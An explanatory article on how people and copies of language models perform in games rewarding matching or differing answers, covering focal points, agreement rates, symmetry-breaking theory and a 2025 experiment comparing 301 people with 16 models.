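# How large language models and humans coordinate in games that reward matching or diverging

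## Matching games, diverging games and how agreement is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are much better than people at giving the same answer as an unseen partner when a game rewards matching. In a November 2025 experiment, two separate runs of one model matched 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for two people. The models are worse than people at giving different answers when a game rewards diverging. Two runs of one model still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for two people.

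Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) obtained these figures in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* by asking people and 16 models the same open questions, such as to name any city in the world. Firms already use language models in hiring, pricing and trading, where a firm sometimes gains by acting as its competitors do and sometimes by acting differently. A model's skill at matching can therefore help or hurt the firm that uses it.

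### The two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a coordination game, players earn a reward only if they choose the same action. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet in a city but have not chosen a place, and neither has a working phone. Each must pick a spot and hope the other picks it too. Each cell in the table below gives Friend 1's payoff, then Friend 2's.

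| | Friend 2: station | Friend 2: museum | Friend 2: park |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Friend 1: station** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Friend 1: museum** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Friend 1: park** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a divergence game, which economists also call an anti-coordination game, players earn a reward only if they choose different actions. For example, two bicycle makers might each be secretly developing one new product. If every niche has room for only one of them, choosing the same niche would start a price war that wipes out both companies' profits.

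| | Firm 2: racing | Firm 2: commuter | Firm 2: children's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: racing** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Firm 1: commuter** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Firm 1: children's** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Players succeed in three of the nine cells in the coordination game and six of the nine in the divergence game. With five options, they succeed in 5 of 25 cells and 20 of 25, respectively. Diverging is therefore easier for players who choose blindly, and it gets easier as the number of options grows. It becomes harder when the players are alike and do not choose blindly, because the reasoning that leads one firm to racing bicycles may well lead the other there too.

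Neither table gives any option a higher payoff than another. Classical game theory assumes that the names of the options don't affect how people play. On that assumption, the friends can do no better than pick at random, which lets them meet one time in three.

### Focal points

People do use the names, and they do much better than chance. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) described puzzles he had tried on what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. One asked respondents to name heads or tails, with a prize for both partners if they named the same side. Thirty-six people chose heads and six chose tails. Another asked people to meet a stranger somewhere in New York City, with no instructions about the place and no way to communicate. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone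 chose noon when also asked for a time.

Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that players who cannot communicate converge on because it stands out. The option must also be unique, or the players still have to choose among several like it. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them where they would go to find a partner. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

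The most common answer also depends on who is playing. Schelling thought his respondents might have favoured Grand Central because they were in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive there. Heath, Ho and Berger (2006), in *Focal points in coordinated divergence*, put the same question to internet volunteers of a wide range of ages. Of the 29 whose only task was to match a partner, 48 percent chose Times Square and nobody chose Grand Central. Noon was still the most popular time, chosen by 48 percent.

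A focal point helps more when there are more options. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) describe two people who win a prize if they independently choose the same whole number from 1 to 100. Choosing at random would give them a 1% chance of matching, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, discusses an objection from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to the idea that following a focal point is rational. Gilbert argues that heads coming to mind first gives nobody a reason to choose it. A player has a reason only if the partner will probably choose heads, the partner has a reason only if the player probably will, and so on without end. Geurts replies that this standard is too strict, because real people reason within limits, know this about each other, and can sensibly take it into account. The dispute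 matters little for the experiments that follow, because players who go by focal points win more often whether or not they could justify the first step in their reasoning.

### Three ways for an answer to stand out

An answer can be common for reasons unrelated to coordination. If most people name a rose when asked for a flower, two people will often match without trying. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated accidental from deliberate matching. They asked one group to answer open questions however they wished. They asked another group to answer the same questions with the aim of matching one other person in the room, whose identity they would never learn. Geurts reproduces the results for four of the questions.

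| Question | Favourite under free picking | Favourite when matching was the goal | Share of that second answer under free picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose, 35.2% | Rose, 66.7% | 35.2% |
| Any colour | Blue, 38.6% | Red, 58.9% | 33.0% |
| Any year | 1971, 8.0% | 1990, 61.1% | 6.8% |
| Any positive number | 7, 11.4% | 1, 40.0% | 4.5% |

In every row, people's answers were far more concentrated when they had a reason to match. In three of the four rows, people also favored a different answer, so they cannot simply have been giving their first thought with more conviction.

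Mehta and colleagues described three forms of salience, or standing out, that can explain such answers. An answer has primary salience if it comes to a person's mind when they have no partner to think about, as blue might for someone who likes blue. It has secondary salience if the person expects it to come to other people's minds. A tulip lover who writes "rose" because most people think of roses first is relying on secondary salience. An answer has Schelling salience if it looks like the natural solution once both players are searching for one. Heath and colleagues give the example of naming a day of the year. My birthday may come to my mind and yours to your mind, but New Year's Day is a better choice if we want to match.

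Choices alone do not always show which form of salience players relied on. Roses could have become more popular because people guessed at each other's first thoughts or because the rose seemed the obvious flower to settle on. Choices of the number 1 are stronger evidence of Schelling salience. When people picked freely, 1 was less popular than 7, 2 and 10, so a player who only tried to guess other people's first thoughts would have had little reason to choose it. But 1 is uniquely prominent among the positive numbers because counting starts there.

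### How people manage to differ

Focal points help players match, but players who want to diverge have to use them differently. Heath and colleagues studied how a minority sets itself apart from a majority, as when the children of crew-cut veterans grew their hair long in the 1960s. They showed each participant a diagram of a population that was 80 percent Group A and 20 percent Group B, and promised some participants a dollar for every question on which they met their goal. The questions were eight of Schelling's puzzles and five new ones, each offering a short list of sports, football teams, presidents, music genres or car styles. Each participant had one of four goals.

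| Condition | Goal | Mean chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling | Match a member of Group A | 26% |
| Coordinate | Match a member of Group A and avoid a member of Group B | 26% |
| Diverge | Match a member of Group B and avoid a member of Group A | 16% |
| Idiosyncratic | Avoid a member of Group A | 82% |

Heath and colleagues scored every answer against two other randomly chosen participants, so the 26 percent in the Schelling condition is the chance of matching two people at once, which is harder than matching one. Success rates still varied widely across tasks. Avoiding the crowd was easy, but the hardest task was avoiding it together with the rest of one's own group.

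People in the Diverge condition used two rules of thumb. One was to skip the most obvious answer and take the next most obvious, so a plurality chose Abraham Lincoln instead of George Washington. The other was to choose the opposite. When participants were told the first-round votes in an election and asked whom to back in the second round, the majority group favoured the leader, while 40 percent of the Diverge group picked the candidate in last place. Heath and colleagues suggest that opposites appeal because they leave room for error. For example, a son who wears his hair only slightly longer than his father's will look just like him whenever the father puts off a haircut.

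People in the Idiosyncratic condition chose obscure answers. They proposed to meet at 9:01 pm or 11:38 am, at a noodle shop or a delicatessen, and nobody else in the experiment gave those answers. This worked because they only had to avoid the majority, who gave obvious answers. In the two-player divergence game there is no majority, and both players are trying to be unusual at once. The results on presidents suggest how this can fail. With five names to choose from, 63 percent of the Idiosyncratic group chose James Buchanan. That would avoid a match with someone who had chosen Washington or Lincoln, but if Heath and colleagues had paired these people with one another and paid them to differ, the same choices would have matched more than two times in five. Players who think alike are less likely to match on an open question with thousands of possible answers, unless they all think of the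 same obscure one.

### The agreement rate

The agreement rate puts matching and colliding on one scale. It is the probability that two independently drawn players give the same answer. To estimate it from a group of N answers, count how many times each distinct answer occurs, call that count m, and add up over all the distinct answers:

agreement rate = Σ m(m − 1) / N(N − 1)

Suppose ten people each name a city, and six choose Paris, three Tokyo and one Oslo. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw two people in order. In 6 × 5 = 30 of them both people chose Paris, and in 3 × 2 = 6 both chose Tokyo. The person who chose Oslo matches nobody. The agreement rate is therefore (30 + 6)/90 = 0.40. The second number in each product is one less than the first because nobody can be paired with themselves. Allowing such pairs would raise the rate to 0.46.

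The same calculation gives 0.75 for Schelling's 36 heads and 6 tails, compared with an expected 0.50 for coin tosses. In a large group, the subtraction makes little difference, so adding the squares of the answers' shares is close enough. For the flower question of Mehta and colleagues, this approximation gives about 0.16 when people picked freely and 0.47 when they tried to match.

The agreement rate between two groups is each answer's share in one group multiplied by its share in the other, summed over all answers. If a second group splits evenly between Paris and Oslo, its agreement rate with the first ten people is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. Researchers also call this measure the coordination index. Aharon and colleagues, who apply it to more than 20 language models, sometimes multiply it by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1 however long the list is.

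If a coordination game pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, a player's expected payoff is the probability of a match, which is the agreement rate. In a divergence game, the expected payoff is one minus the agreement rate. With the same answers, the ten people above would earn 0.40 on average if the game rewarded matching and 0.60 if it rewarded differing. In the experiment of Ballestero and colleagues, two runs of one model would earn 0.72 in the coordination game, compared with 0.31 for people. In the divergence game, they would earn 0.73, compared with 0.96 for people, which is close to the maximum of 1.

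### Models, copies and monoculture

A language model writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. It uses what it learned from training on a large body of text to assign a probability to every possible next word, and the program draws from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.6, Tokyo 0.3 and Oslo 0.1, two independent draws agree with probability 0.46. Halving the temperature makes Paris more likely and raises the probability of agreement to about 0.65, while doubling it makes the three cities more evenly likely and lowers the probability of agreement to about 0.37. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it commits to an answer.

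Copies are separate runs of one model that share no memory or messages. They are like the two friends without phones, except that the friends grew up in different homes, while the copies have identical training. A model's self-agreement rate is the agreement rate between two of its copies.

Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity of algorithms' choices monoculture, and they divide it much as Mehta and colleagues divided salience. Primary monoculture is the similarity of choices when nothing rewards matching or differing. Strategic monoculture is the change in similarity, up or down, that agents make in response to such a reward. When models could name any valid answer, copies of the same model agreed 58 percent of the time, which is the primary part. A reward for matching raised the rate by 14 points to 72 percent, and a reward for differing lowered it by 31 points to 27 percent. The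 models responded strongly to the reward for differing, but copies still matched that often because they started from such a high rate. People picking freely agreed only 14 percent of the time.

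## What theory says identical players can achieve

Two copies of one model still matched 27 percent of the time when rewarded for giving different answers. The lowest match rate that identical players can reach is 1/n if they choose once from n options without communicating. For a question with thousands of possible answers, that limit is almost zero, so it explains little of the 27 percent.

### What random choice guarantees

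A player who knows nothing about the partner can still guarantee a fixed chance of success by choosing each of the n options with probability 1/n. Whatever the partner picks, the player matches it with probability 1/n, so the expected payoff is 1/n in the coordination game and (n − 1)/n in the divergence game.

Ballestero and colleagues prove that no strategy guarantees a higher chance of success than choosing uniformly at random among the n options. The partner may also be choosing this way, in which case every option matches with probability 1/n. With eight options, the best guarantees are 12.5 percent for matching and 87.5 percent for differing.

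Players who rely on focal points give up a worst-case guarantee in exchange for a higher expected payoff. For example, a friend who always goes to the station would never meet one who always goes to the museum.

### Two players with the same strategy

Now suppose both players choose option k with the same probability p_k, so that their agreement rate is Σ p_k². To find its lowest value, take the difference between each probability and 1/n, square it and add up:

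0 ≤ Σ (p_k − 1/n)² = Σ p_k² − 2/n + 1/n = Σ p_k² − 1/n

The agreement rate is therefore at least 1/n, and it equals 1/n only if all options are equally likely. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the players put all the probability on one option. The table shows three shared strategies for a game with three options.

| Probabilities of the three options | Chance of matching | Chance of differing |
|---|---|---|
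| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The first row describes copies of a deterministic program, which always returns the same answer to the same input. Ballestero and colleagues point out that two users who give such a program the same input get the highest possible payoff in a coordination game and the lowest possible in a divergence game. If two bicycle makers gave it the same market report, it would recommend the same niche to both.

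Two of the questions in their experiment asked for a month and a letter of the alphabet, which have floors of 1/12 (8.3 percent) and 1/26 (3.8 percent). Questions about cities or positive numbers have floors near zero. People matched 4 percent of the time, the same rate as players who choose evenly among 25 answers. A rate of 27 percent corresponds to choosing evenly among fewer than four answers.

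A player whose partner chooses uniformly cannot get below the floor, because every option is then equally good. Uniform play is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves more generally that, in games where all players receive the same payoff, a strategy shared by identical players is a Nash equilibrium if no small joint change would improve it.

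The proof supposes that one player could improve on the best shared strategy by choosing some action slightly more often. If all the players make the same slight shift, most of the time nobody's actual choice changes. When something does change, it is nearly always one player's choice, and a change by one player raises the payoff on average. The joint shift would then also raise the payoff, which contradicts the assumption that the shared strategy was already the best. To do better, the players have to use different strategies.

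### Why two people face the same floor

The floor also applies to people paired at random from a large population. Each person's answer is a draw from the same distribution, which is the average of everyone's individual habits. If option k has probability q_k in that distribution, the agreement rate is Σ q_k², which is at least 1/n. Two randomly paired people who each name a month will therefore match at least one time in twelve on average, even if they try to differ.

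People can get close to the floor without randomising, however. Suppose that a third of a city's residents always go to the station, a third to the museum and a third to the park. Every resident is completely predictable, yet two residents drawn at random match only a third of the time. Copies of one model can do as well only if the model itself chooses at random. A short calculation separates the two sources of disagreement:

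agreement between two people = average self-agreement of one person − variety between people

A person's self-agreement is the chance that they would give the same answer twice if asked again with no memory of the first time. Variety measures how far individuals' probabilities lie from the population's. It is the average, over people, of Σ (p_k − q_k)², where p_k is the person's probability of giving answer k and q_k is the population's. For the residents, self-agreement is 1 and variety is 2/3, and subtracting variety from self-agreement leaves 1/3. Copies of one model given the same input have zero variety, so any differences between their answers must come from randomness within the model.

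Each person in the experiment answered each question only once, so the 4 percent agreement rate among people paid to differ could come from individuals choosing randomly, from different people favouring different answers, or from both. The rate therefore does not show that people are good at randomising.

### More players and more moves

Differing gets harder as players are added. Suppose N identical players each choose one of K targets. The first player's choice cannot collide with anything, the second player's misses it with probability 1 − 1/K, the third player's has two targets to miss, and so on. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that uniform choice is the best shared strategy, which gives:

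highest chance that all N differ = (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

This is the calculation behind the birthday problem, in which 23 people have just under a 50% chance of all having different birthdays. With eight targets, the chance that all players choose different ones is at most 0.88 for two players, 0.66 for three and 0.21 for five. The limit holds for every model, prompt and temperature, as long as the players share one distribution. Matching has no such limit, because any number of players can put all their probability on the same target.

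The limits also compound over several moves. Yuan and colleagues built a test environment called DivvyBench, in which two agents might face eight coloured balls on a table. At each step, both agents reach for a ball at the same time without exchanging messages. If they reach for different balls, they collect both. If they reach for the same ball, they collect nothing and waste the step. The fastest possible run takes four steps, with eight, six, four and then two balls on the table. If the agents share one distribution at every step, their chance of such a run is at most:

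7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27

The figure applies only to perfect runs, but DivvyBench allows ten steps. Agents that picked a remaining ball at random would need 8/7 + 6/5 + 4/3 + 2 = 5.7 steps on average and would finish within ten steps 98 percent of the time. Yuan and colleagues tested language-model agents with six existing methods, and all six finished less often than that, so the mathematical limit does not explain their failures.

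### Why identical agents need randomness

Letting the players talk does not help if they are deterministic. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) consider n players who must each choose a different one of n actions. The paper calls players homogeneous if they always produce the same output when given the same input and the same random bits.

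Without random bits, identical players always end up choosing the same action. They start from the same input, so they compute the same first message. They all broadcast it at once, so they all receive the same messages and are again in identical states. This repeats in every round until they act. Patil and colleagues trace this result to the computer scientist Dana Angluin, who proved in 1980 that identical, anonymous processors cannot deterministically take on different roles. Computer scientists use the term "symmetry breaking" for getting identical players to act differently.

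Random bits make it possible. Let each player flip k coins and broadcast the resulting string of heads and tails. Two players with the same string still behave identically and collide. If all the strings differ, the players can put them in alphabetical order, and each can take the action that corresponds to its own place in that order. Patil and colleagues prove that no protocol with k coins per player does better, so the best chance of success is the chance that all n strings differ:

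(1 − 1/2^k)(1 − 2/2^k) … (1 − (n − 1)/2^k)

This is the earlier formula with the K targets replaced by the 2^k possible strings. Broadcasting lets the players spread over as many strings as they like, even if the game has only two actions. Two players succeed with probability 1/2 if each has one coin, and with probability 1,023/1,024 if each has ten.

Patil and colleagues also trained teams of agents that all ran one neural network. In the game with two players and two actions, agents trained with six existing methods never succeeded when each took its highest-rated action, and succeeded half the time when they sampled their actions at random. With three players and three actions, they again never succeeded with their highest-rated actions, and succeeded 22 percent of the time with sampled actions, the same rate as uniform random choice. Agents that broadcast a random number and used the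 resulting ranking succeeded every time in both games. So did agents trained with a method that has them act in a fixed order, because the order already distinguished them.

A language model that samples its words has some randomness, so the theorem does not imply that its copies will collide every time. Experiments are needed to find out how well models can use that randomness.

### Players who differ

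Two players with different distributions, p and r, can fall below the 1/n floor. Yuan and colleagues bound their agreement rate, Σ p_k r_k, by the overlap of the two distributions, which is Σ min(p_k, r_k). The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if the players have no option in common. With K options:

overlap² / K ≤ agreement rate ≤ overlap

The upper bound holds because the product of two probabilities is never larger than the smaller of them. The lower bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products. For identical players, it reduces to 1/K. In the earlier example of two groups naming cities, the shares for Paris, Tokyo and Oslo were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one group and 0.5, 0 and 0.5 in the other. The overlap is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the agreement rate must lie between 0.12 and 0.60. The actual rate was 0.35.

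Players are therefore certain to differ only if their overlap is 0. They are certain to match only if their overlap is 1 and they put all their probability on one option. In larger teams, the most similar pair limits how well the team can differ, and the least similar pair limits how well it can match.

A public role is a label known to all players, such as Leader or Follower, that distinguishes otherwise identical agents. Copies with different labels receive different inputs, so their choices can follow different distributions. One bit of information is enough for two agents to avoid overlap. If the Leader always takes the first ball on the list and the Follower always takes the last, they never pick the same ball, and they clear eight balls in four steps without randomness.

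The label helps only if the agents act on it using the same rule. Copies that ignore their labels still choose from the same probability distribution. Knowing that the partner is a copy helps agents match but gives them no way to break symmetry, as Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. When they told models that they were playing against the same model, some commercial models still scored well.

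The table below compares what two otherwise identical players can achieve when they must choose different actions and have only two to choose from.

| What the players have | Best chance of differing |
|---|---|
| No randomness, with or without messages | 0 |
| Randomness but no messages | 1/2 |
| Ten random bits each and one round of messages | 1,023/1,024 |
| A public role | 1 |

### Past moves as roles

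Players who meet repeatedly can create roles for themselves. Once two agents have reached for different balls, their histories differ, so they could follow a rule in which the agent that took the ball nearer the top of the list keeps taking the first remaining ball and the other keeps taking the last. Only the first step would depend on luck, which would raise the maximum probability of a perfect run from 0.27 to 0.88 (7/8).

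Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analysed repeated games in which players use precedents as focal points. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, objects that the players still have to agree on which precedent to follow. Suppose two players each choose between two actions in two rounds, want to differ, and happen to do so in the first round. They will differ again if both repeat their actions or both switch, but if only one switches, they will choose the same action.

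Before the first round, the chance that players will differ in the second is 3/4 if they share a rule and 1/4 if they have opposite rules. If each picks a rule by tossing a coin, the chance is 1/2, the same as if they ignored the first round. Bhaskar shows that a slight conflict of interest can determine which rule they use. If the players prefer different successful outcomes, taking turns is better than repeating the same outcome, because it gives each player less reason to hold out for their preferred outcome in the first round.

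Bhaskar's objection may be weaker for copies of one model than for strangers, because the similarity that makes copies choose the same action in the first round should also lead them to the same rule afterwards.

*Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem*, by Alpern and Reyniers, shows how indistinguishable agents that cannot communicate can gradually spread out over repeated moves. The process can take longer with more agents.

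### Similar players who know which game they are in

Ballestero and colleagues describe a possible trade-off, in which similarity helps players match but hurts them when they need to differ. The trade-off is unavoidable only for players who behave the same way in both games. Suppose two identical players can each name any of 100 cities. If both always name Paris when the game rewards matching, and each picks a city uniformly at random when it rewards differing, they succeed 100 percent of the time in the first game and 99 percent in the second, almost as well as any pair could do.

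Agents with public roles can adjust how much their choices overlap instead of how random those choices are. Yuan and colleagues measured the overlap between the first choices of two copies labelled Leader and Follower. When the copies reasoned about the scene before acting, their overlap was 0.99 if they had to take the same target and 0.69 if they had to take different ones. Instructing them to work out from the task and their labels who should take what raised the overlap to 1.00 when they needed the same target and lowered it to 0.22 when they needed different ones.

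Identical models can in theory do well in both games, even without roles. They would have to recognise which game they are in and spread their choices when it rewards differing. The theory does not establish whether they do this.

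## People and 16 models answering the same open questions

In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people and 16 language models the same 12 open questions to see how each group responded to a reward for matching or differing. Copies of the same model matched each other more often than people did throughout, even when matching meant losing the reward.

### How the experiment worked

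The researchers asked people and models to name a professional athlete, a car manufacturer, a city, a colour, a disease, a flower, a food, a geometric shape, a letter of the alphabet, a month, a positive number and a character trait. They offered no options to choose from, because language models tend to favour whatever comes early in a list.

Some participants only had to give a valid answer, which the researchers called picking. Others played a coordination game with a randomly chosen partner, and the rest played a divergence game.

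The researchers recruited the people on 24 November through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. The researchers randomly assigned each person a goal: 105 people picked, 99 tried to match and 97 tried to differ. Participants had to pass a quiz on the instructions before they saw the questions. The median participant finished in about four minutes.

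Everyone earned $1 for taking part and could win another $1. In the two games, the bonus depended on one question drawn at random, so before the draw, winning any one question was worth about eight cents. The question drawn was the one about diseases. People who were picking had a 50 percent chance of the bonus if all their answers were valid. People might match more often with more money at stake and more time to think, so 31 percent isn't necessarily the limit of human ability.

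The researchers tried to discourage participants from secretly asking a chatbot, which would have spoiled the comparison. They blocked copying and pasting, hid instructions in the survey page and warned anyone who switched browser tabs. Most people never switched tabs, and many others switched once, plausibly to copy their Prolific ID.

Fifty copies of each model answered each question under each goal, which gave 28,800 answers. For picking, the researchers simply asked for an answer, such as the name of any city in the world. For the games, they told the model that another language model would choose at the same time, and that it would be rewarded only if the two answers matched, in one game, or only if they differed, in the other. They also told it to think thoroughly before answering.

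The models never received the rewards they were promised. Ballestero and colleagues considered payment unnecessary because developers train models to follow instructions. The models' answers did change in the direction the promised reward favoured, so the instructions had an effect. Still, a model could do poorly in a game because of how it handles an imaginary reward, not because it is incapable of doing better.

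The researchers standardized the answers so that differences in spelling or wording would not hide matches. They removed accents and capitalization, corrected spelling by hand and used GPT-5 to merge plurals, acronyms and alternative names for the same thing. About 4 percent of the models' responses ignored the required format. Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered an answer from roughly half of these, and the researchers discarded the rest.

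Three days before recruiting the human participants, the researchers registered their main prediction, that models would beat people at matching and people would beat models at differing. They also registered the agreement rate as their measure, so they could not have chosen the prediction or the measure to suit the results. They planned to test 15 models and ran a sixteenth by accident, but leaving out any one model does not change the findings.

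### Copies, different models and people

The table gives the average agreement rate over the 12 questions.

| Who is paired | Picking | Coordination game | Divergence game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models drawn from the 16 | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The figures for copies compare a model with itself, while the figures for people compare two individuals with different tastes and histories. This is a fair way to study what happens when people who used to decide separately all hand the decision to one model, but a poor way to judge whether models are more predictable than people, because a person asked the same question twice might often repeat the answer too.

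Ballestero and colleagues asked each person each question only once, so they could not measure this. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) gives a rough indication from personality questionnaires in which the same item appeared twice. People repeated their answer about 73 percent of the time, more often than a Qwen model (54 percent) but less often than a Gemma model (99 percent). The 73 percent is not comparable with the 58 percent for copies, because a rating scale has far fewer possible answers than a question about cities and people may remember what they chose.

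Two different models are more comparable to two people than two copies of the same model are. With copies, the models' agreement rate exceeds people's by 44 points for picking, 41 points in the coordination game and 23 points in the divergence game. With pairs drawn from all the models, these gaps shrink to 22, 21 and 4 points.

About half of the gap therefore remains for picking and for matching, but most of it disappears when the goal is to differ. Two models drawn from the 16 would succeed in the divergence game 92 percent of the time, nearly as often as two people. Models do poorly in this game mostly when they are paired with copies of themselves.

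Even the pairs of different models are not wholly independent. DeepSeek built three of its four models in the experiment on Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and the experiment also included other Llama and Qwen models. These shared origins may have raised the average.

*Who Owns That?* (2026) supports the finding that models resemble one another more than people resemble one another. It compares judgments about ownership in 42 scenarios from 108 people and 24 model configurations that each answered five times. The models' judgments were significantly more alike than the people's, even when comparisons between runs of the same configuration were excluded.

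The size of such a difference depends on how similarity is measured. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines earlier evidence that models give similar responses to open-ended prompts. That evidence relied on cosine similarity, a score for how close two texts are in a numerical representation of their content. Two responses to the same prompt score fairly high just because they share a topic, a language and a conversational style. Pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the method used to identify the ideas.

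This problem affects the agreement rate much less. The rate counts only answers that name the same thing, and Ballestero and colleagues measured it for people on the same questions.

### What thinking changes

The models' prompts for the two games included an instruction to think thoroughly, but their prompt for picking did not. Some of the difference between picking and playing could therefore come from the extra thinking rather than the reward.

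Ballestero and colleagues checked this by repeating the picking runs with the missing instruction added. They could use only 14 of the 16 models, because the developers had withdrawn Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Self-agreement fell from 57 percent to 45 percent, and agreement across all pairs of models fell from 35 percent to 26 percent. Both figures are still well above people's 14 percent.

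The new baseline changes how much of the models' behaviour counts as a response to the reward. The table uses the same 14 models throughout.

| Baseline | Self-agreement when picking | Change in the coordination game | Change in the divergence game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction to think | 57% | +16 points | −31 points |
| With the instruction to think | 45% | +28 points | −19 points |

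With the original baseline, the models seemed to respond about twice as strongly to a reward for differing as to one for matching, but with the new baseline they responded more strongly to the reward for matching. The new baseline is better for measuring strategic monoculture because its prompt differs from the reward prompts only in the goal. The original is closer to what people did, since nobody told them to think thoroughly.

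The game results do not depend on the baseline. Copies of these 14 models matched 73 percent of the time in the coordination game and 26 percent in the divergence game.

### How much the models varied

The averages hide large differences between models. The table lists the models by their agreement rate in the divergence game, from lowest to highest. The last column gives the average number of different answers in 50 tries at each question for picking, the coordination game and the divergence game, in that order.

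| Participant | Picking | Coordination game | Divergence game | Different answers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% | 18.6 / 11.3 / 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% | 3.0 / 2.0 / 19.0 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 28% | 40% | 12% | 12.4 / 8.8 / 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% | 4.5 / 1.9 / 18.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 37% | 65% | 12% | 6.8 / 3.4 / 19.3 |
| o4-mini | 57% | 77% | 14% | 3.9 / 2.5 / 23.6 |
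| DeepSeek 14B | 35% | 66% | 19% | 9.4 / 3.5 / 15.1 |
| DeepSeek 70B | 37% | 74% | 21% | 7.0 / 2.8 / 12.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 45% | 70% | 23% | 5.3 / 3.1 / 12.8 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 59% | 74% | 24% | 3.4 / 2.4 / 12.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% | 1.6 / 2.1 / 10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71% | 66% | 28% | 3.6 / 3.8 / 10.0 |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 65% | 28% | 2.8 / 3.3 / 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 68% | 81% | 32% | 3.5 / 1.9 / 12.0 |
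| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% | 4.6 / 2.4 / 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 75% | 42% | 3.3 / 2.5 / 7.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% | 1.4 / 1.2 / 1.7 |

Every model agreed with its copies more often than people agreed with one another, whatever the goal. The gap in the coordination game was smallest for DeepSeek 8B, whose copies agreed 40 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. In an earlier version of the paper, that gap was not significant under the statistical test the researchers had registered. The December 2026 version uses a different test, under which all the gaps are significant.

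Gemma 3 had the best result in the coordination game and by far the worst in the divergence game. It gave only one or two distinct answers in 50 tries under every goal, so its high score for matching does not show that it responded to the reward. Two copies of it would win the divergence game only 7 percent of the time. Without Gemma 3, the average agreement rate in that game falls from 27 percent to 23 percent.

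DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to doing well in both games. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro would win the coordination game 85 percent of the time and the divergence game 88 percent of the time. A model can therefore adjust its answers a great deal to suit the game, although copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro still match three times as often as people in the divergence game.

Three models matched their copies less often when matching paid than when they were just picking an answer. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 89 percent to 79 percent, Claude 3.5 Haiku from 71 to 66 and Phi-4 from 69 to 65. This may not be a failure, because the researchers had described the partner as another language model, not as a copy. A model that switches from its usual answer to one it predicts other models will choose may agree less with its copies and more with other models. Extra reasoning may also have led separate runs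 to different conclusions.

Ten of the 16 models are reasoning models. In the divergence game, copies of the same reasoning model matched each other 17 percent of the time on average, compared with 44 percent for the other six models, or 34 percent without Gemma 3. In the coordination game, the averages were about 70 percent for reasoning models and 76 percent for the others. The two groups also differ in size, age and developer, so reasoning may not be the cause. Phi-4 and its reasoning version differed much less in the divergence game, matching 28 percent and 24 percent of the time.

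People also used a much wider range of answers. In 50 tries at a question, they gave about 19 different answers when picking, 11 when trying to match and 30 when trying to differ. The models averaged about 5, 3 and 13. In the divergence game, o4-mini gave more different answers than DeepSeek-R1 but matched copies of itself slightly more often. This can happen because a few common answers are enough to cause frequent matches, even when many others are given occasionally.

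### The commonest answers

The answers help explain these rates. The table lists the cities that people and models named most often, with the answers of all 16 models combined.

| Goal | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Picking | Paris 14%, New York 11%, London 6% | Tokyo 45%, Paris 39%, Kyoto 7% |
| Coordination game | New York 50%, Paris 23%, London 4% | Paris 53%, New York 27%, London 10% |
| Divergence game | Oslo 3%, several others 2% each | Kyoto 17%, Ulaanbaatar 17%, Reykjavik 7% |

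When matching was rewarded, the models often switched from their first choice. Tokyo fell from 45 percent of their answers to 8 percent, while Paris and New York became more common. When differing was rewarded, they avoided the most famous cities but often chose the same less obvious ones. Ulaanbaatar, like James Buchanan in the experiment by Heath and colleagues, is an unusual answer only if few other players think of it.

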